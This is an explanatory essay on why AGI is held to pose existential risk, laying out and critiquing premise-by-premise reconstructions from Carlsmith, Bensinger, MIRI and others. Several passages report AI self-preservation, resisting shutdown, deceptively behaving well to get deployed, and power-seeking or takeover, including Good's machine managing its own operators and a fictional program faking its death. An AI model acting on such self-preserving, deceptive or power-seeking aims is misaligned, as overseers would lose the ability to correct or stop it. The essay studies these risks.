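# Why artificial general intelligence is held to be a uniquely important problem, and how the risk arguments are built

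## What is claimed, and where the claim came from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do roughly all the intellectual work that people can do. The leading AI companies say they aim to build one. Many researchers think this has higher stakes than almost anything else humanity might do, because the gains could be vast and one kind of failure could be permanent. Others think the danger is remote or the reasoning behind it is faulty. The main ideas in this dispute were in print by 1970, long before these companies existed.

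### Five terms

AGI differs from narrow AI in its generality. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?* (Vold and Harris, 2021) describes general intelligence as the ability to apply the same core set of mental resources to many different tasks. Narrow AI excels at particular tasks but cannot transfer its skill to others. A satellite navigation unit, for example, can only find routes. An AGI would be more like a capable new colleague who can draft a letter, find an error in the accounts and learn the booking system within a week. However, *The Problem* (2024), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, predicts that weaker systems will be worse than people at some things and far better at others, so "human-level" may not accurately describe any machine.

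A superintelligence is an AI system that far surpasses the best humans in nearly all intellectual work, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. Its lead over people in these areas would be like the lead a pocket calculator already has in arithmetic.

An agent is a system that makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, guided by a model of the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and co-founder of MIRI, imagines a visitor to an unfamiliar city whose friend is driving him to the airport (Yudkowsky 2006). The visitor cannot predict which way the friend will turn at any junction, but he can confidently predict that they will end up at the airport. If a road is closed, the friend takes another. Similarly, an observer can know what outcome an agent will bring about without knowing how, and blocking one way of reaching that outcome may only lead the agent to use another.

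A system is misaligned if it has goals, or behaves as if it has goals, that its makers did not intend and would not want. A human version of the problem occurs when managers reward support staff for the number of tickets they close, and the staff start closing tickets without fixing anything. Luke Muehlhauser's timeline of the subject in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, written as lukeprog (2012), includes an early fictional case, Jack Williamson's 1947 novelette *With Folded Hands*. In the story, machines ordered to serve people and guard them from harm end up interfering in every part of life and lobotomising anyone who resists. A machine does not have to be malicious or conscious to be misaligned, and Vold and Harris complain that Hollywood has misrepresented the concern by dwelling on conscious machines that decide to destroy us.

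An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or any other event that permanently destroys most of humanity's long-term potential. The clearest example is an asteroid like the one that wiped out the dinosaurs. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's people would not qualify, because the survivors could rebuild. Scholars disagree about exactly what counts, but Vold and Harris found almost nobody who restricts the term to extinction. Most definitions include some outcomes that people would survive. The most important of these here is disempowerment, in which all or nearly all people permanently lose control over their own future.

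### The argument in five sentences

Intelligence gives power, and machines can become far more intelligent than we are. Their goals may differ from ours, in which case they would compete with us for control of the world, and we might not be able to undo the result.

People usually support the opening sentence by pointing out that humans overcame lions and wolves through intelligence rather than better teeth. The last sentence separates this worry from ordinary worries about faulty technology, since engineers learn from crashes, and here there might be nobody left in a position to learn. The sentences about goals and about undoing the result contain "may" and "might", and the conclusion depends on how strongly one reads those words. Read weakly, they support the conclusion that a disaster could happen. To conclude that it probably will, one has to replace both with something close to "will".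 Writers on both sides shift between these readings, so it helps to separate three claims that are often made together.

### High stakes, some risk, likely catastrophe

The mildest claim is that AGI matters enormously, for good or ill. The British statistician I. J. Good made it in 1970, in a passage that lukeprog reproduces. Good wrote that even if the chance of an "ultraintelligent" machine arriving soon was small, the repercussions would be "so enormous, good or bad" that people should start considering the possibility. He wanted an association founded for the purpose, and hoped the safeguards would be thoroughly discussed by 1980. Yudkowsky (2015) notes in *The Value Loading Problem* that people can be concerned about superintelligence without thinking it is near. The claim also covers more than the danger of misaligned machines. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research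 group Forethought, lists longer healthy lives and great material abundance among the possible gains. The dangers it lists include takeover by misaligned AI, takeover by whichever people control the AI, and new weapons.

A stronger claim is that AGI carries a risk of catastrophe too large to neglect. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the scientists who developed the neural networks behind today's AI, has said he would advise governments to assume a 10% chance that these systems wipe out humanity within 20 years. Someone can accept that figure and still expect things to go well. But Hinton has also put the existential threat at more than 50%, in an April 2024 remark that MIRI quotes next to the 10% estimate.

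MIRI makes the strongest of the claims, that catastrophe is the likely result. It expects human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like the field's present understanding and methods. That claim is conditional, whereas Hinton's 10% is a forecast for a stated period and already accounts for the chance that nobody builds superintelligence. The two claims cannot be compared without allowing for this difference. MIRI also believes that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could avert the disaster.

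These claims need different amounts of support. The claim of high stakes requires only that very capable machines would have very large effects. The claim of serious risk also requires a believable path to permanent loss, with no step so improbable that the whole path can be ignored. The claim that catastrophe is likely requires that such a path, or several together, be more probable than not. An objection can therefore succeed against MIRI's position without refuting Hinton's lower figure. For example, showing that engineers will probably manage to control advanced AI does not show that governments can reasonably ignore the chance that engineers will fail.

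Vold and Harris observe that events of this kind are unprecedented, so the arguments for expecting them have to be theoretical rather than based on past cases. Yudkowsky points out that astronomers can assign a small yearly probability to an asteroid strike, while nobody has equivalent statistics for AI. He takes this lack of data as a reason for more worry, but it could as easily be a reason to distrust anyone's estimate of the risk, including his.

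### From Turing's lecture to Bostrom's book

The novelist Samuel Butler wrote in 1863 that machines would one day hold supremacy over the world, and he recommended destroying every one of them. Alan Turing, the mathematician who laid much of the groundwork for computer science, raised the same idea more soberly in a talk on *The '51 Society*, a BBC radio discussion programme made in Manchester. Most of the talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), is about how one might teach a machine. Turing proposes starting with a simple machine that can learn from experience and giving it to a schoolmaster, who has two keys to press, one for pleasure and one for pain.

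Turing discusses the consequences only in the final paragraph. He expected intellectuals to fear for their jobs, but thought they were probably mistaken, since they would have plenty to do in trying to keep up with the machines. Once machine thinking had started, he argued, it would soon overtake ours. The machines would not die, and they could improve their thinking by talking to one another. "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control," he concluded. Turing thus added the claim that superior ability would lead to control. He did not explain why the machines would use their ability in that way or say whether people would suffer from it, and he offered all this "for the sake of argument". According to *Mocking AI Panic*, he thought such machines were a remote prospect that, if they arrived at all, would almost certainly do so within a thousand years.

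Good, who had worked with Turing on codebreaking during the war, opens *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." He defined this as a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones. Good called this feedback loop an intelligence explosion. The first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

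With that condition, Good introduced the problem of control, which Turing had left out. He had already written in 1959, in another passage in lukeprog's timeline, that the explosion might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. By 1970 he had an answer to people who proposed cutting the power. He said the machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and later replace them with robots. He advised watching the machines' motivation, as one should with politicians. He also thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, as the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge recalled in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). That forecast was wrong, which counts against his judgement of how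 soon the machine would come, but his reasoning about control would apply whenever it came.

The next text to change the argument was Yudkowsky's book chapter *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008). In the draft, Yudkowsky reports that as of January 2006 he could find no major works on the topic to cite. Much of what he added concerns mistakes people make when they picture intelligent machines. They think of a gifted professor and conclude that intelligence is no match for guns or money, overlooking that human intelligence produced both. They also overlook how tiny the gap between the village idiot and Einstein is on a scale running from an amoeba to a person. And they imagine that any mind must resemble their own, though human minds may be only a small part of the range of possible minds.

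His other contribution was to separate what a machine could do from what it would do. Yudkowsky mocks the leap from one to the other as the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake, in which someone argues that because a superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, the future will be full of enormous cheesecakes. Pessimists commit the fallacy when they conclude that AI will wipe us out because it could, and optimists when they conclude that it will cure our diseases because it could. What a powerful system does depends on its goals, and Yudkowsky thought the real task was to work out how to build one whose good effects people could vouch for in advance. Failure did not require malice, because an AI that neither loved nor hated us might, he wrote, have another use for the atoms we are made of. He thought the problem was probably solvable but expected that nobody would solve it in time.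 He also meant the "positive" in his title seriously, and said that AI might be humanity's best hope against other existential risks.

Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who co-edited the volume containing that chapter, developed these scattered ideas into a systematic case in *Superintelligence* (2014). Vold and Harris credit him with the first explicit statements, in this book and a 2012 paper, of two theses on which the argument still rests. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, so a very intelligent machine would not necessarily be kind. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful, such as survival and resources. A machine whose goal was to prove theorems and one whose goal was to make paperclips could both use more computers,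 and neither could finish its work after being switched off.

Some of the scenario appeared first in fiction. lukeprog points to *The Adolescence of P1*, a 1977 novel in which a program learns to preserve itself, gathers resources, and fakes its own death so that it can grow in secret. Bostrom gave a general reason to expect such behaviour from machines that nobody had designed to be malicious. This filled a gap in Turing's lecture, in which control simply passes to the more intelligent party. Vold and Harris, who reconstruct the argument as a list of premises, say that even Bostrom's book-length defence does not set it out explicitly.

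### The 2025 book

The strongest current form of the argument is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky published in September 2025 with Nate Soares, the president of MIRI. Yudkowsky and Soares expect every human being to die if anyone builds a superintelligence using methods at all like today's. They therefore call for an international halt, whereas Good had said that human survival depended on building the machine early.

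Their reason has largely to do with how developers now make AI. Developers train a modern system by adjusting an enormous number of internal values until its output improves, rather than by writing rules they could check, so they only partly understand how it works. In 2006, Yudkowsky described a danger of this kind. He worried that researchers might arrive at AI by combining algorithms that worked, without deeply understanding the whole system, and would still believe it was friendly. That was one possible path among several at the time, but by 2025 he and Soares could present it as the way the whole industry operates.

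The "anyone" in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* includes careful laboratories. The book argues that they would fare no better than reckless ones, because neither kind knows how to give such a system the goals they choose. That is a very strong claim about a young science. A reader who thinks engineers will learn to do this in time, or that present methods already come close, has grounds to reject the book's conclusion while still taking Hinton's 10% seriously.

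## The argument written out as premises

The five-sentence version of the argument is too loose to test, because a sceptic can reject the conclusion without being able to say which sentence is false. Several writers have therefore set the argument out as explicit premises. Their versions differ in content and in logic, so an objection that defeats one may not defeat another.

### Carlsmith's six premises

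The most detailed version comes from Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, does not ask the reader to imagine AGI or superintelligence. He asks only for systems that meet three conditions:

- Advanced capability: the system does better than the best humans at some tasks that bring real power today, such as scientific research, hacking, political strategy or persuasion.
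- Agentic planning: it is an agent in the sense given earlier.
- Strategic awareness: its model of the world is good enough to represent what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people.

AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, plans its moves, but it models only the game, so it has no strategic awareness. A program that writes a very good business plan on request is not planning in Carlsmith's sense unless it produces the plan to further an objective it has. As a rough test of strategic awareness, he asks whether the system could work out, about as well as a person, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off.

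He calls systems that meet all three conditions APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). His premises concern what will happen by 2070:

1. Building APS systems will become possible and affordable.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways, on any input they would meet in use, than to build ones that would do so but still look attractive to deploy.
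4. Some deployed APS systems will meet inputs on which they do seek power in unintended ways, with very large effects (he suggests more than $1 trillion of damage between them).
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until, taken together, it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

There can be an incentive to build dangerous systems, in the sense of premise 2, even if nobody wants the danger. If people buy tables, and the only tables anyone can make are flammable, then there is an incentive to make flammable tables. Premise 3 is a comparison, so Carlsmith can hold it and still believe that safe systems are possible. The failures he has in mind come from problems with a system's objectives. In a 2022 talk, he contrasted an employee who gives a bad presentation through incompetence with one who cleverly steals the company's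 money. Only the thief, who is competent but has the wrong aim, resembles a misaligned machine. A system passes Carlsmith's test if it behaves well in the circumstances it actually meets, so a firm can also solve the problem by reliably keeping a dubious system away from inputs that would make it misbehave.

Each premise after the first is conditional on all those before it. To judge premise 4, the reader has to suppose that APS systems are feasible, that the incentives are strong and that safe systems are much harder to build, and then ask how likely failures on that scale would be. Someone who expects safe systems to be easy to build may mistakenly count that doubt twice, marking down premise 4 as well as premise 3. Carlsmith gives each premise a probability and multiplies them, a disputed procedure.

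Carlsmith's argument depends on every premise, so rejecting one is enough to reject the argument. He suggests several possible objections. Collections of specialised programs might do most of the work without anything that plans strategically, which would undermine premise 2. Training that penalises visible power-seeking might do much to prevent such behaviour, which would undermine premise 3. People might also contain a series of worsening failures and respond to them with recalls, laws or bans, which would undermine premise 5.

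Disproving some of Carlsmith's premises would not show that people are safe. He accepts that power-seeking machines could still cause a catastrophe. Researchers might build APS systems out of curiosity, even without a strong incentive, or systems that fall short of his three conditions might seek power anyway.

He also doesn't assume a sudden leap in capability or a single machine that comes to dominate the world, though many people think the argument needs both. Many misaligned systems competing with one another would be enough, provided people had lost out to all of them. He points out that no single human rules the world, yet chimpanzees are still powerless relative to us.

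### Defaults that hold unless something intervenes

The philosopher David Chalmers once asked whether there was a canonical statement of the argument for "AGI ruin", with premises and a conclusion. In reply, Rob Bensinger of MIRI wrote one about what he calls STEM-level AGI, meaning AGI with the basic mental machinery to reason about the hard sciences as well as people do. The premises that Bensinger (2023) gives in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* are, in substance:

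1. A system at this level that understands its situation, and does not value human survival for its own sake, will want to kill everyone, given the chance.
2. Systems at this level will not value human survival for its own sake.
3. Developers will scale up early systems until they understand their situation and are able to kill everyone.
4. If it is very likely that no breakthrough comes first, then premises 1 to 3 make it very likely that early systems will kill everyone.
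5. It is very likely that no breakthrough will come first.

Bensinger concludes that early STEM-level AGI will very likely kill all humans, where "early" means within five years of the technology's invention. He calls each of the first three premises a strong default. Premises 1 and 2 hold unless there is a breakthrough in alignment, the work of giving AI systems the goals their makers intend. Premise 3 holds unless there is a breakthrough in either alignment or global coordination.

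Bensinger's critics can either deny the default he describes or point to an exception. Similarly, someone who doubts that milk left on a stove will boil over can argue that the stove is barely warm, or that a cook is watching the pan and will turn down the heat. For premise 3, Bensinger lists some ways the default could be wrong: machines might be unable to do science at the human level, intelligence might offer no way to take over the world, or early systems might not be clever enough to use the ways that exist. A critic who relies on an exception has to predict a breakthrough and argue that it would be enough. Bensinger admits that premise 5 is stronger than he needs, since a breakthrough could come and still be too small to prevent disaster.

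The wording of his exceptions leaves little room for the possibility that engineers will solve alignment through a long series of modest improvements, none of which anyone would call a breakthrough. Engineers often make technologies safe this way, and a reader who expects the same for alignment should reject the defaults themselves.

Premise 4 is also open to attack, though it looks like a formality. If each of the three defaults independently has an 80% chance of holding, all three hold about 51% of the time, which is not "very likely". Bensinger anticipates the objection that the defaults may not be jointly strong enough. One of his replies is to define a "strong default" as one strong enough to make premise 4 true. This saves premise 4 but makes premises 1 to 3 harder to defend, because each must then be close to certain.

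His support for premise 1 also contains two claims. The weaker one is that developers who take no care over a system's goals will build something dangerous. The other, which he calls much stronger, is that even the most safety-conscious developers will fail, at least with systems powerful enough to stop everyone else's from destroying the world. He needs the stronger claim because he expects the technology to spread to many developers within months or years, so a careful laboratory would have to stop other developers' dangerous systems as well as keep its own safe. A reader who accepts only the weaker claim would instead need to ask whether careful developers could restrain careless ones in time.

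Bensinger writes that the real reason for expecting ruin is "a probabilistic update based on many lines of evidence." He does not think a deduction like this one is what persuades people. The view is therefore harder to refute than the argument, because someone who gives up one premise may still be persuaded by the rest of the evidence.

MIRI's own statement of its position, which it revised in December 2025, has five key points:

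1. AI capabilities will not stop at the human level.
2. A superintelligence is very likely to behave in a goal-oriented way.
3. It is very likely to pursue the wrong goals.
4. Building a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethally dangerous.
5. A sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert the catastrophe.

Points 1 to 4 form a chain, and point 5 is an exception to it. Bensinger's version has two exceptions, while MIRI's has one, because MIRI doubts that even a well-funded crash programme would solve alignment. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% unless there is an aggressive response soon. Point 4 contains two claims that a reader can accept or reject separately: that a misaligned superintelligence would have reason to act in ways that wipe us out, and that it would be able to.

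One can also reject this version by disputing how much time developers will have. MIRI expects human-level systems to lead quickly to superintelligence. It also thinks that some of the worst problems will not appear until systems are already dangerous, which would force developers to solve them on the first try. When MIRI posted the document to LessWrong, an online forum, a commenter objected that it relied on very fast progress. The commenter argued that if developers had three years to work with near-human systems first, judging whether a takeover was likely would be far more complicated. The objection is fair but not decisive, because three years of practice would help only if lessons from weaker systems carried over to stronger ones, which MIRI denies.

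MIRI's shorter *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* emphasizes different premises. It opens with the claim that companies are releasing systems they do not understand. It then argues that sufficiently intelligent AIs will likely develop persistent goals, that developers are far from being able to choose those goals, and that a superintelligence without worthwhile goals would very likely cause our extinction. The first and third claims are about the current state of AI science, so a critic could defeat this version by pointing to progress in understanding and training AI, without saying anything about the nature of intelligence.

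### Everything that must go right

An argument about risk can start by listing the things that must all go right for survival, then ask how likely it is that none of them fails. A submarine crew, for example, survives a dive only if the hull is sound, every hatch is shut and the air supply works. Each condition added to such a list makes survival less likely, whereas each premise added to a chain like Carlsmith's makes disaster less likely.

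MIRI argues that a superintelligence could prepare many ways of taking over at once, and that only one of them would have to work. It also argues that a cautious project that halts does nothing to stop an incautious one. If both claims are right, people would have to block every route and restrain every developer to prevent a takeover.

The two forms can describe the same possibilities. If a disaster needs several things to happen, survival needs only one of them not to happen. For the submarine, any one of several things is enough for disaster, so survival requires avoiding all of them. A step belongs in the chain if getting that step right would be enough by itself to prevent the disaster, and on the list if the disaster could still happen. Carlsmith's disaster cannot happen if nobody ever builds APS systems, so premise 1 is a link in the chain. If one laboratory aligns its system, another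 laboratory's system can still cause the disaster, so that success is only one item on a list.

Carlsmith's chain even contains such a list. His premise 4 requires only that some deployed systems fail badly. If 100 different systems each had an independent 1% chance of doing so, the chance of at least one bad failure would be about 63%. If they were all copies of one system, they would tend to fail together, and the chance would be much closer to 1%. In either case, premise 5 would be true only if the failure grew until it disempowered nearly everyone.

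The way to attack a list of conditions for survival is to show that people could survive without meeting one of them. A submarine with watertight compartments can survive an open hatch. Similarly, people could survive a machine going wrong if they and well-behaved AI systems could contain it. To address the effect of framing, Carlsmith added an appendix with versions of his argument that conclude "we'll be fine" instead of "we're doomed".

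### Shorter reconstructions

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) reduce the argument to two premises. The first, which they call the singularity claim, is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and that people could not control it. The second is the orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goals. The conclusion is that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk.

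Müller and Cannon accept both premises, suitably interpreted, but reject the argument because they think "intelligence" has a different sense in each. If they are right, the conclusion does not follow even if both premises are true. They allow that AI could still cause very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

Their reconstruction has another gap, because the orthogonality thesis does not establish how many of the possible goals would lead a superintelligence to harm people, and so cannot show that disaster is likely. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky fills this gap by combining orthogonality with instrumental convergence to conclude that an AGI will by default do things we regard as harmful. A critic can argue that the goals machines actually acquire will mostly give them little reason to seek power.

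Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the philosophical literature, separate two arguments that other writers tend to run together. They present the argument from power-seeking as answers to four questions:

1. Why might AI systems seek power?
2. Why might they succeed in getting it?
3. Why might that lead to catastrophe?
4. Why would people build and deploy such systems?

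Proponents usually argue that power helps with most goals, that very capable systems would be good at acquiring it, and that these systems would then compete with people for resources and control. They add that people would deploy such systems anyway, either because of commercial or military rivalry or because the systems deceptively behaved well. Bales and colleagues define the systems by their skill at tasks that bring power, not by general intelligence, so Müller and Cannon's objection to the word "intelligence" applies less here.

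The singularity argument, which Bales and colleagues take from Chalmers, has three premises. The first is that there will be human-level AI. The second is that if there is human-level AI, there will soon be AI that surpasses most humans. The third is that if there is AI that surpasses most humans, there will soon be AI far above the human level. Chalmers adds "absent defeaters" to each premise, meaning that it holds unless something prevents it, such as a disaster, a shortage of resources, or a lack of will to continue. Bales and colleagues observe that some of these defeaters offer little comfort, since a disaster big enough to end AI progress for good would probably itself be a global catastrophe.

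Each argument can support the other. A misaligned system might improve itself to gain power, and so start the runaway process. Or human developers might start it and end up with an extremely capable system that is misaligned. But neither argument depends on the other. The singularity argument implies nothing about harm, because its conclusion would hold whether the superintelligence was kind or hostile. And AI systems might gain power without any runaway process. Software is easy to copy, so they could become very numerous, and people might hand power to them, as when an army lets AI control its drones. Showing that progress will level off would therefore defeat the singularity argument and rule out one way for AI to gain power, but not the others.

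To reject the power-seeking argument, a critic has to show that at least one of the four questions has no good answer. But Bales and colleagues advise reading both arguments as trying to show that catastrophe is plausible rather than highly probable, so evidence that it is merely unlikely would not refute them.

### Which version needs which claim

In the table below, a number refers to the premise, point or question that contains the claim. "Assumed" means that version of the argument relies on the claim without listing it, and a dash means the version does not rely on it.

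| Claim | Carlsmith | Bensinger | MIRI | Müller and Cannon | Bales and colleagues: power-seeking | Bales and colleagues: singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility: people can build such systems | 1 | Assumed | 1 | 1 | Assumed | 1 |
| Incentives: people will want to build them | 2 | 3 | 2 | – | 4 | Assumed |
| Speed: capabilities will rise quickly | – | 3 | 1 | – | – | 2, 3 |
| Goals: the systems may have the wrong ones | 3 | 2 | 2, 3 | 2 | Assumed | – |
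| Power-seeking: wrong goals lead to a contest with people | 3, 4 | 1 | 4 | – | 1 | – |
| Failure of correction: people cannot stop it | 5 | 3, 5 | 3, 4 | 1 | 2 | – |
| Badness: the outcome is a catastrophe | 6 | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed | 3 | – |

The versions differ most in how much they depend on AI improving quickly. Good evidence that AI will improve slowly would badly damage the singularity argument and weaken Bensinger's and MIRI's cases, but Carlsmith could accept it and change only his estimates. More of the versions include the claim that people could not correct a failure. Carlsmith makes it a separate premise, while Müller and Cannon include it in the wording about control in their first premise, where a reader may grant it without noticing. Carlsmith warns that compressing an argument into very few premises can hide how many separate things have to be true.

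### Facts, definitions and values

*Why They Disagree* (2025), a paper on disagreement about AI risk, classifies the premises in the debate as factual, definitional or evaluative. Carlsmith's first five premises are essentially factual. They are somewhat vague forecasts, but someone alive in 2070 could check most of what they predict.

Unlike the first five, Carlsmith's sixth premise depends partly on a value judgement. Loosely following the philosopher Toby Ord, he defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures realistically open to human civilisation. Whether disempowerment would do that depends on what the machines would do once they were in charge and on how good or bad that would be, and no observation can settle the second question. A person who expected the machines to be conscious, happy and wise might grant the first five premises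 and still deny the sixth. Carlsmith does not claim that humans have a deep right to power over AI systems, and he thinks that sharing power with them may ultimately be the right path. He wants to avoid machines forcing that path on people who have not chosen it and do not yet understand what is at stake.

Bensinger and MIRI largely sidestep this question by predicting that everyone will die. Few readers need an argument that this would be bad, and Bensinger says he wrote about human survival partly so that ordinary people could see the point without a philosophical debate. He cares more about the claim that the machines would probably create nothing else of significant value in our place. Predicting that machines will kill everyone makes the value judgement easy, but it leaves Bensinger and MIRI with a harder factual claim to defend than Carlsmith, whose argument requires only that machines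 take control permanently.

The sceptics' premises also include value judgements. *Why They Disagree* reconstructs the case made by Marc Andreessen, an American venture capitalist who dismisses the whole argument as unfounded speculation. One of his premises, that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof, is a standard for deciding what to believe, so no discovery about AI could refute it. Someone who thinks even a small chance of permanent loss justifies precautions will reject that standard, and their reasons won't depend on facts about AI either.

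Andreessen also argues that claims without testable hypotheses are closer to religion than to science. Carlsmith partly answers this objection by setting a deadline of 2070, which he chose so that he and many of his readers could expect to live to see his claims confirmed or falsified. Andreessen's remaining objection is that worried people contradict themselves by imagining a machine capable enough to destroy the world yet so limited that a bug or blind rule-following would derail it. This may be a fair criticism of some stories, but it is a weak objection to Carlsmith's argument, in which machines go wrong as the clever thief does, by competently pursuing the wrong aim.

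## Whether greater intelligence brings greater power

People are slower than leopards and weaker than gorillas, yet they decide whether either animal has anywhere to live. In most versions of the argument, human intelligence explains this power, and more intelligent machines could gain similar control over people. The rest of the case depends heavily on this premise, because without it a highly intelligent, badly misaligned machine might not pose a great danger. Critics dispute both this explanation of human dominance and the inference that machines could dominate people as people dominate animals.

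### Gorillas and the second species

The best-known version of the comparison is what the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the gorilla problem in *Human Compatible* (2019). About ten million years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas also gave rise to the human line. Gorillas now have almost no say in their own future, which depends on what people do with their forests. Russell asks whether people could keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with machines considerably more intelligent than they are.

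Farmers and loggers clear gorilla habitat because they want the land, not out of ill will. Gorillas survive partly because other people protect them. The comparison therefore supports the conclusion that the weaker party's future depends on what the stronger party wants. Whether machines would want anything harmful is a separate question.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo makes a more detailed version, the second species argument, in *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020). He argues that people control the world more than any other species does because their intelligence lets them coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology. He expects AI systems to eventually surpass people at the tasks that maintain this control. If the systems did not want to obey, humanity might become only the second most powerful species on Earth. Ngo's version is easier to test than Russell's because Ngo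 specifies what intelligence does for people. A critic can ask whether machines would be better at running organisations or developing technology without first settling what intelligence is.

The comparison with gorillas is flawed because people will design the machines, decide when to release them, and be able to test and restrict at least the early ones, while gorillas had no such control over people. This advantage may let people correct a failure in time, but it does not affect what the machines could do if people did not use it.

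### What "intelligence" means

Legg and Hutter, two AI researchers, once collected some 70 expert definitions of intelligence, and no two quite agreed, according to the essay *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* (2026). Two of the meanings in use matter most here. Carlsmith has in mind a loose bundle of cognitive abilities, such as planning, learning and communicating. Legg and Hutter themselves settled on an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and in 2007 they turned this into a formula:

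Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its intelligence. μ is an environment, which is anything the agent can act on and get observations and rewards from, such as a maze or a game of chess. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. Σ sums the results over every environment a computer could simulate. An environment with a 3-bit program has a weight of 1/8, and one with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, so simple environments count for more. An agent scores highly by doing well in many environments. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program.

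Under Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, it almost follows that a more intelligent agent is better at achieving its goals. It is harder to show that a real machine is intelligent in this sense, and high exam marks would not show it. Exam marks are good evidence of at least some of the abilities in Carlsmith's definition, but whether those abilities bring power is an open question. A writer who uses exam marks as evidence of intelligence in Carlsmith's sense, then relies on Legg and Hutter's definition to link intelligence to power, has not shown that the machine's abilities would bring it power.

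Legg and Hutter's formula is a weighted sum of performance across environments. An agent could therefore score very high by excelling at mazes, chess and countless other tasks, yet do badly in the environment that matters here, a planet with eight billion people on it. Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, argues that to call something intelligent is to judge how well it handles particular situations, not to identify a property it has regardless of context. On that view, one should ask how machines would handle the situations in which people win and lose power, which is close to Ngo's question.

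### Mice and horseshoe crabs

Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled them. Mice have spread over most of the world, while chimpanzees survive in shrinking patches of African forest. This would be very odd if power rose steadily with intelligence.

The usual answer is that intelligence brings great power only above a threshold. Below it, extra intelligence helps an animal survive but does little else. Klotz reports, for example, that bird species with relatively larger brains have lower death rates. Above the threshold, which only humans have crossed, creatures can talk, plan together and pass on what they learn, and their advantages accumulate.

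A threshold explains why chimpanzees have little power over mice, but it weakens the argument about machines. The fact that humans crossed one threshold is no evidence that there is a higher one. So a machine somewhat cleverer than people might have no more power over us than a chimpanzee has over a mouse.

Proponents can reply that machines would not need a second threshold, because they would already be past the existing one, using the same science, trade and writing as we do, perhaps much faster. Klotz, a critic of the premise, accepts that among people the side with more advanced technology has tended to prevail over decades or centuries. This is decent evidence that large differences in capability still matter above the threshold. However, the winners did not have better brains than the losers, so it is evidence about the power of technology and supports the premise only if more intelligent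 machines would develop technology faster.

Klotz's main challenge is that less intelligent species have lasted far longer than humans. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, while horseshoe crabs have existed for over 450 million years and cyanobacteria for around three billion. He adds that mass extinctions have not favoured the cleverer species. He judges species by how long they last because a clever species is bound to win on more familiar measures of success, such as technology.

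This is a fair warning against human vanity, but a species can last a long time without being in control. Horseshoe crabs outlived the dinosaurs, and drug companies now catch them and drain some of their blood to test medicines for contamination. The gorilla problem is about who controls whom over the coming decades, and Klotz concedes that intelligence confers extraordinary power on that timescale. His more troubling suggestion is that general intelligence may be the only survival strategy in nature that produces existential threats to the species that has it. He expects even a well-aligned AGI to inherit this liability.

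### Culture and cooperation

In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of food in the Australian interior. They ate nardoo, a fern on which the local Yandruwandha people lived, but they did not know how to prepare it properly and starved even though they ate plenty of it. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich tells the story in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) to show how little people can achieve by intelligence alone. On his account, people dominate the planet because of cumulative culture, the stock of knowledge and skills that each generation inherits, improves and passes on. No individual could work out even a small part of it. Mark Changizi, an evolutionary neurobiologist, also attributes our modern powers to cultural evolution, which has built on a fairly small advantage in brains over the other apes.

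If Henrich is right, a brilliant machine on its own might fare no better than Burke and Wills. But developers train AI systems on a large part of what people have written, so the systems begin with much of the culture that took us thousands of years to accumulate. One system can also pass on what it has learned to a million copies, whereas each human child has to start again. Henrich's evidence is therefore a reason to worry less about one brilliant mind outwitting the world and more about large numbers of systems that learn from people and from one another.

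Some cultural knowledge, such as a technician's feel for a delicate instrument or a politician's sense of whom to trust, is hard to write down and never gets recorded. Machines that lacked this knowledge would have to learn it on the job or rely on people who had it, which could hold them back for some time.

If Changizi is right that our biological lead over the other apes is small, then a small difference between minds was enough to produce an enormous gap in power once culture amplified it. He did not draw this uncomfortable conclusion himself, and thought artificial intelligence was centuries away.

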